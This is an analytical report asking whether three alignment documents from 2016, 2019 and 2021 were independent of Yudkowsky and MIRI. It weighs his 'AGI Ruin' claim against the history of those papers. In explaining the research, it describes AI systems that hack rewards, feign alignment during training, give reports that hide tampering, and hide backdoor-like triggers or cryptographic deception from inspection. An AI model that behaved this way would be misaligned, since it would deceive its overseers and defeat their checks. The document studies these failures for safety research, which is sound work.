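# Were the other lists of AI alignment problems independent of Yudkowsky and MIRI?

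## The claim and the three documents set against it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Much of the writing about it describes difficulties, meaning reasons why alignment may fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky has been writing about these difficulties since the early 2000s. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, in 2000, and published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. The list has 43 numbered points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match or outdo people at most kinds of thinking, would kill everyone on Earth if developers carried on as they were.

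Toward the end of the list, Yudkowsky wrote that a real peer of his would have been able to produce the same document without prompting, and that apparently nobody had. Other researchers had published their own accounts of alignment difficulties in 2016, 2019 and 2021. Whether those accounts count against his claim depends on what they contain and how much he and MIRI had influenced their authors.

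### What the lethalities list contains

Yudkowsky wrote for readers who already accepted orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals all give a system reason to gather resources and to stop people from interfering. The original text of *AGI Ruin* is still on MIRI's website. In its preamble, Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think alignment was impossible in principle. He guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

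In points 1 to 9, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can avoid the problem. Ordinary engineering proceeds by trial and error, but there is no second attempt if a failed one kills everyone, and he attributed most of the danger to this. Choosing not to build a powerful system only delays the danger, because hardware and algorithms keep spreading to less careful groups. Building a weak, safe system does not stop somebody else from building a strong, unsafe one. He concluded that someone must align a system powerful enough for a "pivotal act", a single step that prevents any rival from destroying the world. His usual example, which he said he did not recommend, was burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI systems.

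Points 10 to 36 cover the technical difficulties. Developers have to train a system in conditions where its mistakes are harmless, and its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions where mistakes do harm. Training optimises a loss function, which measures how badly a system is doing, but Yudkowsky argued that even hard training on an exact loss function does not make optimising that function the system's own goal. Reward signals are also unsafe to rely on, because a capable system can raise the signal by deceiving or replacing the people who send it. Human raters make predictable errors, which a system will learn. Nobody can read the inside of a large neural network well enough to tell whether it is planning something. If developers build a detector for bad thoughts and train against it, they partly select for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

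### What Yudkowsky wrote about other researchers

Yudkowsky's criticism of the field begins at point 38, where he said he did not think AI safety researchers were being "remotely productive" on the lethal problems. He thought this was because almost all of them had picked problems on which they could appear to succeed, publish and get funding. He also thought the field could not tell real progress from false progress, so another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

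In point 39 he wrote, "I figured this stuff out using the null string as input." "Null string" is a programmer's term for an empty text. He had little hope of real work from people who had waited for someone to persuade them, but he admitted that he did not understand the ability to notice lethal difficulties unaided and did not know how to teach it. In point 40 he rejected the idea of paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each. He argued that they had proved themselves where feedback is quick and clear, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad without Yudkowsky "standing over their shoulders". He conceded that very talented people had better odds if they were interested and had done the reading, especially if they were still in their twenties.

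The most relevant claim is in point 41, where Yudkowsky wrote that reading the list cannot turn anyone into a core alignment researcher. That takes the ability to "spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you", which "is what makes somebody a peer of its author". He assumed that some of his analysis was wrong, but thought that finding and repairing the errors would take the same ability as writing the document before he did, "which nobody apparently did", even though he had been busy with other things for about five years. He allowed that somebody might have all the knowledge and simply be unable to write, but he was not hopeful about this. He was still the one writing the list 21 years after he had entered the subject and seven years after others in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had begun to notice it. He inferred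 that humanity had "only one gamepiece that can do that".

In points 42 and 43, Yudkowsky also argued that there is no written plan for survival, and that most organisations lack one because he has not had time to yell at them personally. He wrote that in a world that was going to survive, key people would look for the flaws in their own plans and would not leave the whole job of pointing out lethal problems to "one tired guy with health problems".

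In point 41, Yudkowsky observed that no such list had appeared and concluded that nobody else was able to write one. But people leave documents unwritten for many reasons, including a belief that their time is better spent elsewhere, and poor prose is the only such reason he considered. Earlier documents are worth examining partly because they show what other researchers did write down when they chose to.

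MIRI also publishes a revised version of the essay, last updated on 21 May 2025. It omits points 37 and 39 to 42, including the demand about peers, but keeps edited parts of points 38 and 43, which still express a low opinion of the field. The new opening explains orthogonality and instrumental convergence from scratch, which suggests the revision is meant for newcomers, so the omission is weak evidence that Yudkowsky changed his mind.

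### Three earlier documents

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, addressed the machine-learning community. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a research group at Google, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. Their topic was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial, and they thought that one could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, a subject they considered prone to loose speculation. They named five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

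- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean.
- Reward hacking, or scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight, or supervising a system when proper checks are too costly to make often: the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object.
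- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift, a change between the conditions of training and those of use: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

These problems are harder than the examples make them look, though none sounds catastrophic. An obvious way to limit side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, in proportion to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state *s*ᵢ and the starting state *s*₀. But Amodei and his co-authors pointed out that such a robot would also resist changes made by nature or other people. A better version compares the present state with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. "Nothing" is hard to define, however, because a robot that suddenly stops while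 carrying a heavy box isn't really being passive.

Three years later, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper about what goes on inside a trained system. They gave no employers on the title page, but they credited MIRI with supporting the research, and MIRI announced the paper on 7 June in *New paper* (2019). Their central term, "mesa-optimizer", means a trained model that itself searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective, which may differ from the objective its developers trained it on. They offered the term as a replacement for "optimization daemon", an older name for an unwanted optimizer that arises inside another optimization process.

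Their illustration is human evolution. Natural selection is an optimisation process that, to a first approximation, selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, just carry out routines that selection has favoured. Humans also make plans, but far more for food, comfort or company than for the frequency of their genes in the next generation. In the ancestral environment, pursuing these aims was compatible enough with reproduction. Once circumstances changed, people could pursue them and decide to have no children. In this picture, evolution optimised for passing on genes but produced brains that optimise for other things. The authors cautioned that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. They used it mainly to explain the concepts and, to some extent, to show that such a mismatch can happen.

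This led them to distinguish two tasks. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers want. Inner alignment means making the mesa-optimizer's objective match the training objective. Suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training record would look the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skillfully to the furniture.

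The most worrying case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as intended during training because this serves a different goal of its own. In the paper's example, a robot plays five rounds on a grid. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training can alter the robot only after each of the first two rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, training leaves it alone, and it can reach B in the remaining three. Good behaviour in training is therefore the better strategy for a robot whose objective is B, assuming it knows all these facts. More generally, the paper lists three conditions for deceptive alignment: the system must have an objective that extends beyond the next update, have some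 model of the training objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. The paper leaves open how likely real systems are to meet these conditions.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) deals with a model that has information its supervisors lack. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it knows when human checks cannot reveal it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Christiano and Mark Xu were then the only people at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was about a year old. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in those years.

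The three authors imagined a vault that holds a diamond and an AI system that operates the vault's machinery. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a human judge. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the judge sees the same picture of a diamond on its pedestal. The system could hardly have predicted the faked picture without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and the task is to get that information out.

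A natural approach is to add a component that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the right answer. Two different reporters would pass that training. One translates the model's picture of events into human terms and would reveal the tampering. The other works out what a human would believe after watching the video and would answer that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers on the simple cases, so nothing in the training evidently favors the honest one. Mistakes in the human labels would even give the dishonest one an advantage, because it reproduces them.

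The underlying problem is ontology identification, which means finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the things humans care about. A person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "out of the country", while the model might record what occupies each point in space. Translating between these is easy, but nobody knows how to specify the translation for a sufficiently alien model.

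These three documents are natural candidates for a counterexample because each describes difficulties at length, came out before June 2022, and does not have Yudkowsky as an author. Two came out during the five years or so in which, by his account, anyone else could have written the list. The three also address different parts of the list. *Concrete Problems* covers badly chosen objectives, Hubinger's paper covers the goals that training produces, and the ELK report covers what supervisors cannot see. Hubinger and Christiano both rejected Yudkowsky's claim in 2022, and Christiano (2022) offered the ELK report as a counterexample in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

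The three documents' ties to MIRI vary considerably, at least on paper. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, four at technology laboratories and two at universities, whereas MIRI paid for at least part of the 2019 research. The documents are also connected to one another. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and the ELK report, and Hubinger and his co-authors thanked him for comments on their drafts. Christiano joined OpenAI after his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to a December interview with him. Introducing Hubinger in an interview that February, Filan (2021) said he was a research fellow at MIRI and had interned at OpenAI, working with Christiano.

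### Two questions to keep apart

People can cite these documents against Yudkowsky to show that the field can find hard problems without him, or to argue that the problems must be real because several groups have arrived at them. The two arguments require different kinds of independence.

Whether the field needs Yudkowsky depends on what would have happened without him. An idea is counterfactually independent of him if someone would have found it even if he had never existed. A researcher's idea can meet this standard even if they have read everything he wrote, for instance because anyone who trains robots would soon have run into the same problem. Point 41 also requires that nobody prompted the writer. Even an excellent document fails the test as Yudkowsky worded it if someone else pointed out the problem or asked for it to be written up.

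Corroboration is the support a claim gains because several sources assert it, and its strength depends on how each source got the idea. If three neighbours each saw smoke, there is strong evidence of a fire. If one saw smoke and told the other two, there is only one observation, even if all three sincerely repeat it. Agreement between the lists therefore counts most where the ideas arose independently, with no input from Yudkowsky either directly or through other people. Indirect influence is harder to rule out, because his ideas could have travelled through anyone who was employed, trained or funded by MIRI, or who regularly discussed research with its staff. This report calls these people the MIRI circle.

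So the same document can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on the other. If a researcher learned the subject at MIRI and then discovered several new difficulties, that would be good evidence that Yudkowsky is replaceable, but her agreement with him about the old difficulties would add little evidence that they are real. Even independent agreement can be wrong, because two groups that have never met can share a false assumption about how future systems will work.

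Some of the arguments need no corroboration. Anyone can check that the two reporters in the vault example give the same answers in training, regardless of who noticed it first. Agreement matters more on questions that nobody can yet check so directly, such as how likely ordinary training is to produce a mesa-optimizer, or whether a powerful system would deceive the people who train it.

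## What a counterexample would have to show

When Yudkowsky wrote that nobody else had produced his list, he could have meant several different things, and his critics have not all answered the same one. Four readings of the claim are worth separating:

- Nobody else could have written the whole list unprompted.
- Nobody else adds new difficulties to it.
- Nobody else found the difficulties on it without his influence.
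- The field would stop finding difficulties without him.

Yudkowsky's words in point 41 are closest to the claim about the whole list. But one participant in the 2022 discussion thought Yudkowsky's main complaint was that nobody else was discovering anything new to add, and Yudkowsky's remarks about the null string and the single gamepiece suggest the other two claims.

### Writing the whole list

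The best evidence against the claim about the whole list would be a document of similar scope, written before June 2022 by someone nobody had asked to write it. It would not have to contain the same points. Hubinger complained in 2022 that every overview reflects its author's choices about what matters most, so no two authors would produce the same selection. If there are 100 difficulties worth writing down, an author can pick 36, the number of points Yudkowsky made before he turned to the state of the field, in about 2 × 10²⁷ ways. Two authors who picked at random would share about 13 points, because each point on one list has a 36% chance of being on the other. Real authors favour the difficulties they think central and should overlap more than that, but even two very capable ones would differ on many items.

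Even if no such document exists, someone might have been able to write one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On AGI Ruin*, pointed out that at most a handful of people in AI safety had written enough to have the necessary skill. He also thought that readers would not tolerate so much ranting and contempt from anyone but Yudkowsky, and that another author would have felt obliged to write something more polished. Yudkowsky himself took years and then published a version he was unhappy with. Mowshowitz concluded only that the lack of such a document is poor evidence for or against the existence of people who could have written it. He does not work in AI safety and agrees with most of the list, so he had no obvious motive to make this concession.

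Agreement after publication also proves little. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted that there is probably no physical reward function that an arbitrarily intelligent system could safely optimise as hard as possible (close to point 18 of the list), and that training a system to maximise reward does not generally make reward its motive (close to point 16). This shows that he understood the arguments in 2022, but only his earlier writing can show that he had them before Yudkowsky published. Mowshowitz distinguished between understanding the list, being able to recreate its arguments, and being able to come up with similar arguments about things it leaves out. Yudkowsky treated the last two as one ability. If they are separate, somebody might be able to correct and extend the list without having been able to write it.

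After people asked why he never challenged anyone to write a similar list, Yudkowsky (2022) tried a direct test with a smaller task in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. He asked readers for principles of corrigibility, roughly the properties that make an AI system accept correction or shutdown. He was writing his own version in one afternoon, about 2,200 words for a work of fiction, and he invited readers to do better before he published it. He didn't expect the exercise to persuade anyone, and said he would fail many tests himself if other people built them around things they found easy.

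One real merit of the test was that nobody could copy an unpublished text, although Yudkowsky had written about some of the principles before. One reader came up with 15 principles in about 40 minutes, including a penalty for acquiring resources, fast external watchdogs, and an independent system to explain the AI's reasoning to people. One commenter called it the best list so far. Another objected to an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, because it might destroy everyone who could rebuild it. A different reader spent 1.5 to 3 hours on a longer list, but doubted that Yudkowsky's concept of corrigibility was coherent.

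Nobody had agreed on how to judge the answers. In a reply to Yudkowsky's challenge, Christiano predicted that the outcome would be a matter of taste, and he said he saw the claim about the lethalities list in much the same way. He thought a list of principles was the wrong thing to write and offered a single idea instead. Suppose a cleaner breaks your vase. You would rate him well if he told you, less well if he quietly cleared up the pieces, and worse still if he made a feeble attempt to hide them. But you would rate him best if he bought an identical vase and lied convincingly. Highly rated behaviour therefore falls into two groups, honest conduct and successful deception, with badly rated behaviour in between. Christiano thought this gap was the main useful idea about corrigibility. Someone with his priorities might never write a list like Yudkowsky's, however well he understood the subject.

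The exercise showed that several people could produce plausible material quickly when asked. But a public challenge can never test whether they would have done so unasked, which is part of point 41.

### Adding new difficulties

To refute the claim that nobody else adds anything, a critic needs to name an important difficulty that Yudkowsky had not already described. The difficulty still counts if the person who identified it had read all his work, or even wrote it down at his request.

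Hubinger offered five candidates in 2022, after Yudkowsky invited him to name difficulties that the list had left out. One concerned adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Hubinger argued that this can never rule out deception, because some things are easier to recognise than to produce. For instance, a model might misbehave only when somebody shows it the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers may have no practical way to find them, so they would never see the bad behaviour. Another candidate was that, without access to the training process, even perfect tools for inspecting a finished model could not show that it is safe, because the model might have hidden its deception cryptographically.

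Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn the five difficulties into a post and to keep going for as long as he could. He also said that, to a noticeable extent, he had been trying to list more central difficulties than these. That distinction is fair, but it changes the claim from "nobody else adds new difficulties", which one good example would refute, to "nobody else adds new central difficulties". Critics can refute the second claim only if somebody says what makes a difficulty central before looking at who found it.

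Hubinger's time at MIRI doesn't matter here, because the claim is about what other people produce, wherever they learned to produce it. A MIRI-trained author can therefore refute this claim, but not the claim that nobody found the *existing* difficulties without Yudkowsky's influence. Insiders could also refute the claim about the whole list. One commenter believed that Yudkowsky would not have expected even Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, to produce enough of it independently. If the commenter was right, the claim covers Yudkowsky's closest colleagues too.

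The claim that the field would stop without Yudkowsky needs different evidence, and it has two versions. The first is that the field would stop if he stopped working now. New difficulties that other people described during the five years when he was busy elsewhere count against this version, provided he did not suggest them. The second is that the field would never have started if he had never existed. To refute this version, a critic has to show that somebody else would probably have started it, not just that other people carried on after he did.

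### Three kinds of independence

Whether somebody found a difficulty without Yudkowsky's influence depends on what counts as influence. An author had *no contact* with him if she never encountered his ideas, directly or through other people. She took a *different route* if she knew his ideas but reached a particular one through her own observations or reasoning. *Counterfactual independence* is a property of the idea rather than the author.

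If an author who had no contact with Yudkowsky or his work finds an idea, the idea is counterfactually independent too, because she would have found it in a world without him. If there was contact, an idea can be independent in one sense but not the other. Yudkowsky's essays may persuade a physicist to change careers, and she may then discover a difficulty he has never thought of. She found it herself, but without him she might have stayed in physics and nobody else might have noticed the difficulty. Another researcher may copy an idea from Yudkowsky that three people with no connection to him were about to publish. That idea would have been found without Yudkowsky, even though this researcher got it from him.

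If a pupil proves a theorem that her teacher did not know, she cannot have got it from him, however much contact they had. Her proof is good evidence that other people can prove theorems, but no evidence that they would have taken up the subject without him. It also matters who posed the problem. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, copied two unsolved statistics problems from Jerzy Neyman's blackboard, mistaking them for homework, and solved them. The solutions were Dantzig's own, but Neyman had supplied the questions. The questions are the contribution in a list of alignment difficulties, so an author in Dantzig's position would have done original work and still have been prompted.

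Agreement between two readers of the same book is harder to judge. If both repeat a figure from page 50, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the book itself. But if both notice that the figure contradicts a table on page 80, each has checked something, and the second reader's finding supports the first's, though their agreement doesn't show that the table is right.

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace were two such readers. Both had read Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Darwin read him in 1838 and saw that, if more animals are born than can survive, those with useful variations will tend to live and breed. Wallace had read Malthus in the 1840s and drew the same conclusion during a fever in 1858. He sent his essay to Darwin, and a scientific society in London heard papers by both men that July. Wallace had already read Darwin's account of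 his voyage on the *Beagle*, and Darwin had told him by letter that he was working on the origin of species, without explaining his theory.

Historians credit both Darwin and Wallace with the idea of natural selection, although Wallace would not count as independent if independence required no contact with Darwin. He does count because Darwin had not told him the idea, and many other people had read Malthus without thinking of it. Their agreement supports the step each took for himself, from population pressure to selection. It gives much less support to Malthus's claim about population, which both had taken from him. The idea of natural selection also did not depend on Darwin, because Wallace had written it down before Darwin published it.

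### What the history of science suggests

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that cases like this were normal. In a 1961 paper on single and multiple discoveries, he described 264 discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had studied, each made independently by two or more scientists. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton argued that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining.

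His explanation was that when scientists learn that somebody has already published the result they are working towards, many of them drop it, so later readers find only one name. This applies to Yudkowsky because so much of his work was already online. Anyone who later noticed the same difficulty and searched for it might well have found his version, and then either cited him or written nothing, but neither response shows that they needed him to notice the difficulty.

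Merton also asked how this could be true if great scientists are exceptional. His example was Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, who made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made. It took about 30 other scientists, some of them famous, to match those 32. On this view, a genius does alone what many other people would have done between them. Yudkowsky could then be right that no other single person was able to write his whole list, but wrong that humanity would have missed the difficulties on it.

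Merton and Barber chose their 264 cases because each had several discoverers, so the cases cannot be used to estimate what share of all discoveries have more than one. Most of them also come from established sciences, where many people were working on similar questions, while alignment had very few researchers for most of Yudkowsky's career. A later discovery may also come too late to help. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them only in 1900. The 34-year delay did little harm to genetics, but Yudkowsky believes that humanity has a deadline, so for his purposes it is not enough that somebody would have found a difficulty eventually.

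### Whether anyone could refute the claim

An obvious objection to the claim about influence is that it could rule out everyone who knows enough to write about alignment. By 2016 it was hard to work on AI alignment without having heard of Yudkowsky, and people who have never heard of the field won't publish lists of its problems. If having heard of him, or of the field he helped to start, disqualifies someone, then nobody could pass the test, even if dozens of researchers were capable of finding everything on the list. The lack of successful candidates would therefore not be evidence about whether such researchers exist. Yudkowsky sometimes writes as though he applies this standard. When he asked Hubinger for further difficulties, he offered "bonus points" for any that he had not invented himself, and said that much of the field was himself "wearing various trenchcoats".

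The best way to judge independence is to check for influence one idea at a time. Hearing that AI may be dangerous doesn't help someone notice that an honest reporter and a dishonest one can give the same answers in training. Drafts, letters, acknowledgements and the dates of earlier posts often contain evidence of whether an author could have met a particular argument before writing it down. Evidence can also come from people outside the field, such as an economist who studies how employees exploit a bonus scheme or an engineer who complains that a program has cheated at its task. They may describe a difficulty on the list without using any of the field's vocabulary. Researchers could also repeat the corrigibility test more carefully, with Yudkowsky's answers sealed and a marking scheme that both sides accept in advance.

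This reply works well for narrow technical ideas and less well for broad ones. Almost anyone who joined the field will have absorbed the idea that a powerful system might resist being switched off, so an insider's work is little evidence of whether people would find that idea unaided. For such ideas, the only good evidence comes from people who wrote before Yudkowsky did or who worked well away from his readers. The claim about influence is therefore testable, but the three documents of 2016, 2019 and 2021 could never have refuted its strictest form.

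### The same standard for Yudkowsky

If any contact with earlier thinkers rules out independent discovery, then Yudkowsky's own work doesn't qualify either, since he has named several writers who told him the subject was important. He later amended "null string" to something closer to an almost empty string. His best defence is that those writers gave him the topic and he found the difficulties himself. That is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it is allowing that a person can have contact with earlier thinkers and still make the discovery independently. They have to allow the same for Christiano or Hubinger when the evidence is equally good.

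The strength of the evidence depends partly on dates, because when two people state the same difficulty, only the later one might have copied it from the other. Where Yudkowsky was first, it is fair to ask other people how they reached the idea, but his priority does not extend to everything that followed. He was also inconsistent about how much priority is worth. In his corrigibility challenge he said that, as far as he knew, he had invented all but two of the principles of the kind he wanted, and he gave "low impact" as an example of his own. He added that he would not find it hopeful if somebody else had got there first, because ideas on that level had always seemed easy to propose. If they are easy to propose, then having proposed them is also poor evidence that he has rare ability.

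One of his two exceptions was quantilization, which he credited to Jessica Taylor. In this method, a system picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If Yudkowsky claimed to have thought of quantilization separately, he would be the one who had to produce the dated notes.

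## How Concrete Problems in AI Safety came to be written

When *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, none of its six authors worked at MIRI, and they reported no funding from it. By affiliation and funding, it is the most independent of the three documents, but at least three of its authors already knew MIRI's ideas well. Christiano had done mathematical research that grew out of a MIRI workshop, and Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky in person about how AI might go wrong.

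### The authors' contact with MIRI

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three outsiders to discuss MIRI's strategy: Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, and Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities. In the transcript that MIRI released, Karnofsky said he had called the meeting because he had "a lot of conversations with Dario and Jacob" in which they complained about MIRI's strategy. Steinhardt and Amodei therefore knew enough about MIRI to have objections before the meeting.

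During the meeting Yudkowsky raised two difficulties closely related to problems in the 2016 paper. The first resembles reward hacking. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published the following January, he described an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with them. He meant this as one example of a class of failures. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that the class seemed implausible to them.

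The second is an extreme case of distributional shift. Steinhardt doubted that a procedure that had chosen well 10,000 times would suddenly suggest something disastrous. Yudkowsky answered that 10,000 trials in simulation and one in the real world are not draws from the same distribution. If somebody tested 1,000 items from a barrel whose contents never changed, Yudkowsky would trust the next item to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. But he argued that a system that became superintelligent would work under conditions nobody could have tested beforehand. Amodei had already raised a milder worry, that an AI might act wrongly because its vision system had misread the world, but he thought such an AI could probably learn the limits of its own vision.

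Three months later Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser alone, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased transcript of that conversation too. Steinhardt thought MIRI's way of talking was putting academics off. To interest them in safety, he would point to the harm poorly engineered systems can do and to people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. He recommended thinking about a sliding scale from present systems to those a few decades away, and showing researchers a specific next difficulty they could work on.

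In 2016, Steinhardt and his co-authors took an approach close to the one he had argued for. They concentrated on accidents, gave growing autonomy as a reason to expect more of them, and proposed small experiments for each problem. Muehlhauser said that he had once drafted a similar pitch, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and that some people disliked it because it might lead researchers to do work of little value.

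He disagreed with some of MIRI's views, including the orthogonality thesis, which he had found on MIRI's website. He also did not expect decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, to be relevant to AI safety, although it was then a large part of MIRI's research. He told Muehlhauser that people could think the problem was important without accepting MIRI's unusual beliefs about self-improving AI, since he didn't hold all of them himself.

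Steinhardt published an essay on long-term and short-term challenges to AI safety on his blog in June 2015, a year before the paper. Amodei and colleagues wrote that this essay and Christiano's posts about controlling AI had inspired parts of their work. Steinhardt and Christiano had both spent time with MIRI, although they were writing about their own ideas.

There is much less evidence about the other three authors. Olah met Amodei at 19, on his first visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, and later sat next to him at Google Brain, so he could have heard about MIRI's ideas from Amodei. It is unclear whether Olah, Schulman or Mané had direct dealings with MIRI before June 2016, or how much Steinhardt had written on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. The lack of a known record is weak evidence that there was no contact, since the details of the 2013 meeting are public only because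 MIRI recorded it and published the transcript.

### Why they wrote the paper

Amodei gave his reasons in an August 2016 interview, published as *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). He had worked on speech recognition, where a system could nearly match a person on clear recordings of unaccented Americans but perform terribly on accented or noisy speech. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which reinforced his concern. He had also become interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, because such systems were starting to control physical equipment.

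He found a fair amount of earlier work on parts of what worried him, but it was scattered across largely unrelated literatures. He wanted to bring it together and update it for modern neural networks. He also mentioned the influence of Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). He had been reading them for a while and found them "quite thought provoking". He described his disagreement with people who worried about long-term risks as "more tactical", because he wanted to work on problems that he could test. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what would happen if an extremely powerful system had the problems in the paper, especially side effects and reward hacking.

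Amodei told his interviewer that his interest in AI safety had started with these failures of deployed systems, but the dates suggest that he already knew about the subject. He said he had been working in AI for a couple of years, and in October 2013 he was still a biophysicist who had a lot of conversations about MIRI's strategy. He had therefore heard Yudkowsky's arguments before he saw speech recognisers fail, though the failures may well have persuaded him when Yudkowsky had not. Without MIRI, he might have written about unreliable speech systems without describing them as a problem of AI safety.

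Amodei and Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, discussed the paper in a conversation among the founders that Anthropic published in December 2024. Amodei recalled that he was putting off another project, which he had since forgotten, when he and Olah decided to write down some open problems and connect them to the machine learning of the time, because people usually discussed AI safety so abstractly. Another founder recalled looking for a way to help in 2016 and being told he would need to be very good at decision theory.

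A speaker, evidently Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He said many researchers did not take safety seriously. The idea was therefore to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He thought the paper had been important for creating a consensus that the subject was real, but that its list was not really the right set of problems.

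If Olah remembers this correctly, the authors chose their problems partly because sceptical colleagues would accept them. In that case, they were not trying to discover new difficulties, so the paper is poor evidence about whether they could have. Their citations are also a less reliable guide to influence, because people who want to reassure machine-learning researchers have a reason to cite other machine-learning researchers, even for an idea they first met on LessWrong. There is no evidence that the authors did this, and they did cite Yudkowsky, but a missing citation is weaker evidence of independence here than it would be in an ordinary technical paper.

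The paper also tested two of the disagreements from 2013. Yudkowsky had said that MIRI would need to get problems 50% or 80% solved before it could hand them to academics, while Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English was enough. Amodei and Karnofsky had also thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety, and Yudkowsky disagreed. In 2016 Amodei reported that the response to the paper had been even more positive than he expected. It included praise from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had publicly argued against long-term worries about AI. This supports Amodei's side, but he was judging his own paper two months after it came out, and people can praise a research agenda without working on it.

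### Citations and acknowledgements

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has 170 references. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a critique published in 2024, describes the original as a survey of 170 papers from which its authors derived a taxonomy. Amodei described a less systematic process. He said he already had four or five kinds of problem in mind when he wrote about the literature, so the references show which work the authors connected to each problem, but only sometimes where they got the problem.

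Six of the 170 works cited in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are by Yudkowsky or MIRI researchers. The paper cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk twice, both times next to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as an example of concern about powerful AI. The other five are technical papers on subjects such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, including Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilization. *Concrete Problems* mentions all five in one sentence near the end and does not use any of them to develop its five problems.

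Another seven entries come from people at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. That count includes his book and a paper that Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. FHI was separate from MIRI, but its ideas were not independent of Yudkowsky's. Bostrom had written a paper with Yudkowsky, and Armstrong posted regularly on LessWrong.

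Amodei and his co-authors placed MIRI and FHI in a "futurist community". They wrote that MIRI had studied some of the same issues, naming wireheading (an agent tampering with its own reward signal), environmental embedding (the fact that an agent's reward has to exist somewhere in the physical world) and counterfactual reasoning. But they thought MIRI had done so "at a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning. They described their own work as the empirical study of practical problems, which they expected to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

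Concrete Problems in AI Safety thanks 29 people for feedback or discussion. About half worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, including Peter Norvig and Jeff Dean at Google, Shane Legg at DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI. Others were academics, such as Aaron Courville in Montreal, Chelsea Finn at Berkeley and the philosopher Toby Ord at Oxford. The paper thanks Taylor, who worked at MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff, who had written a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013, but not Yudkowsky himself. It also thanks Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, who all worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded several of the authors at some point.

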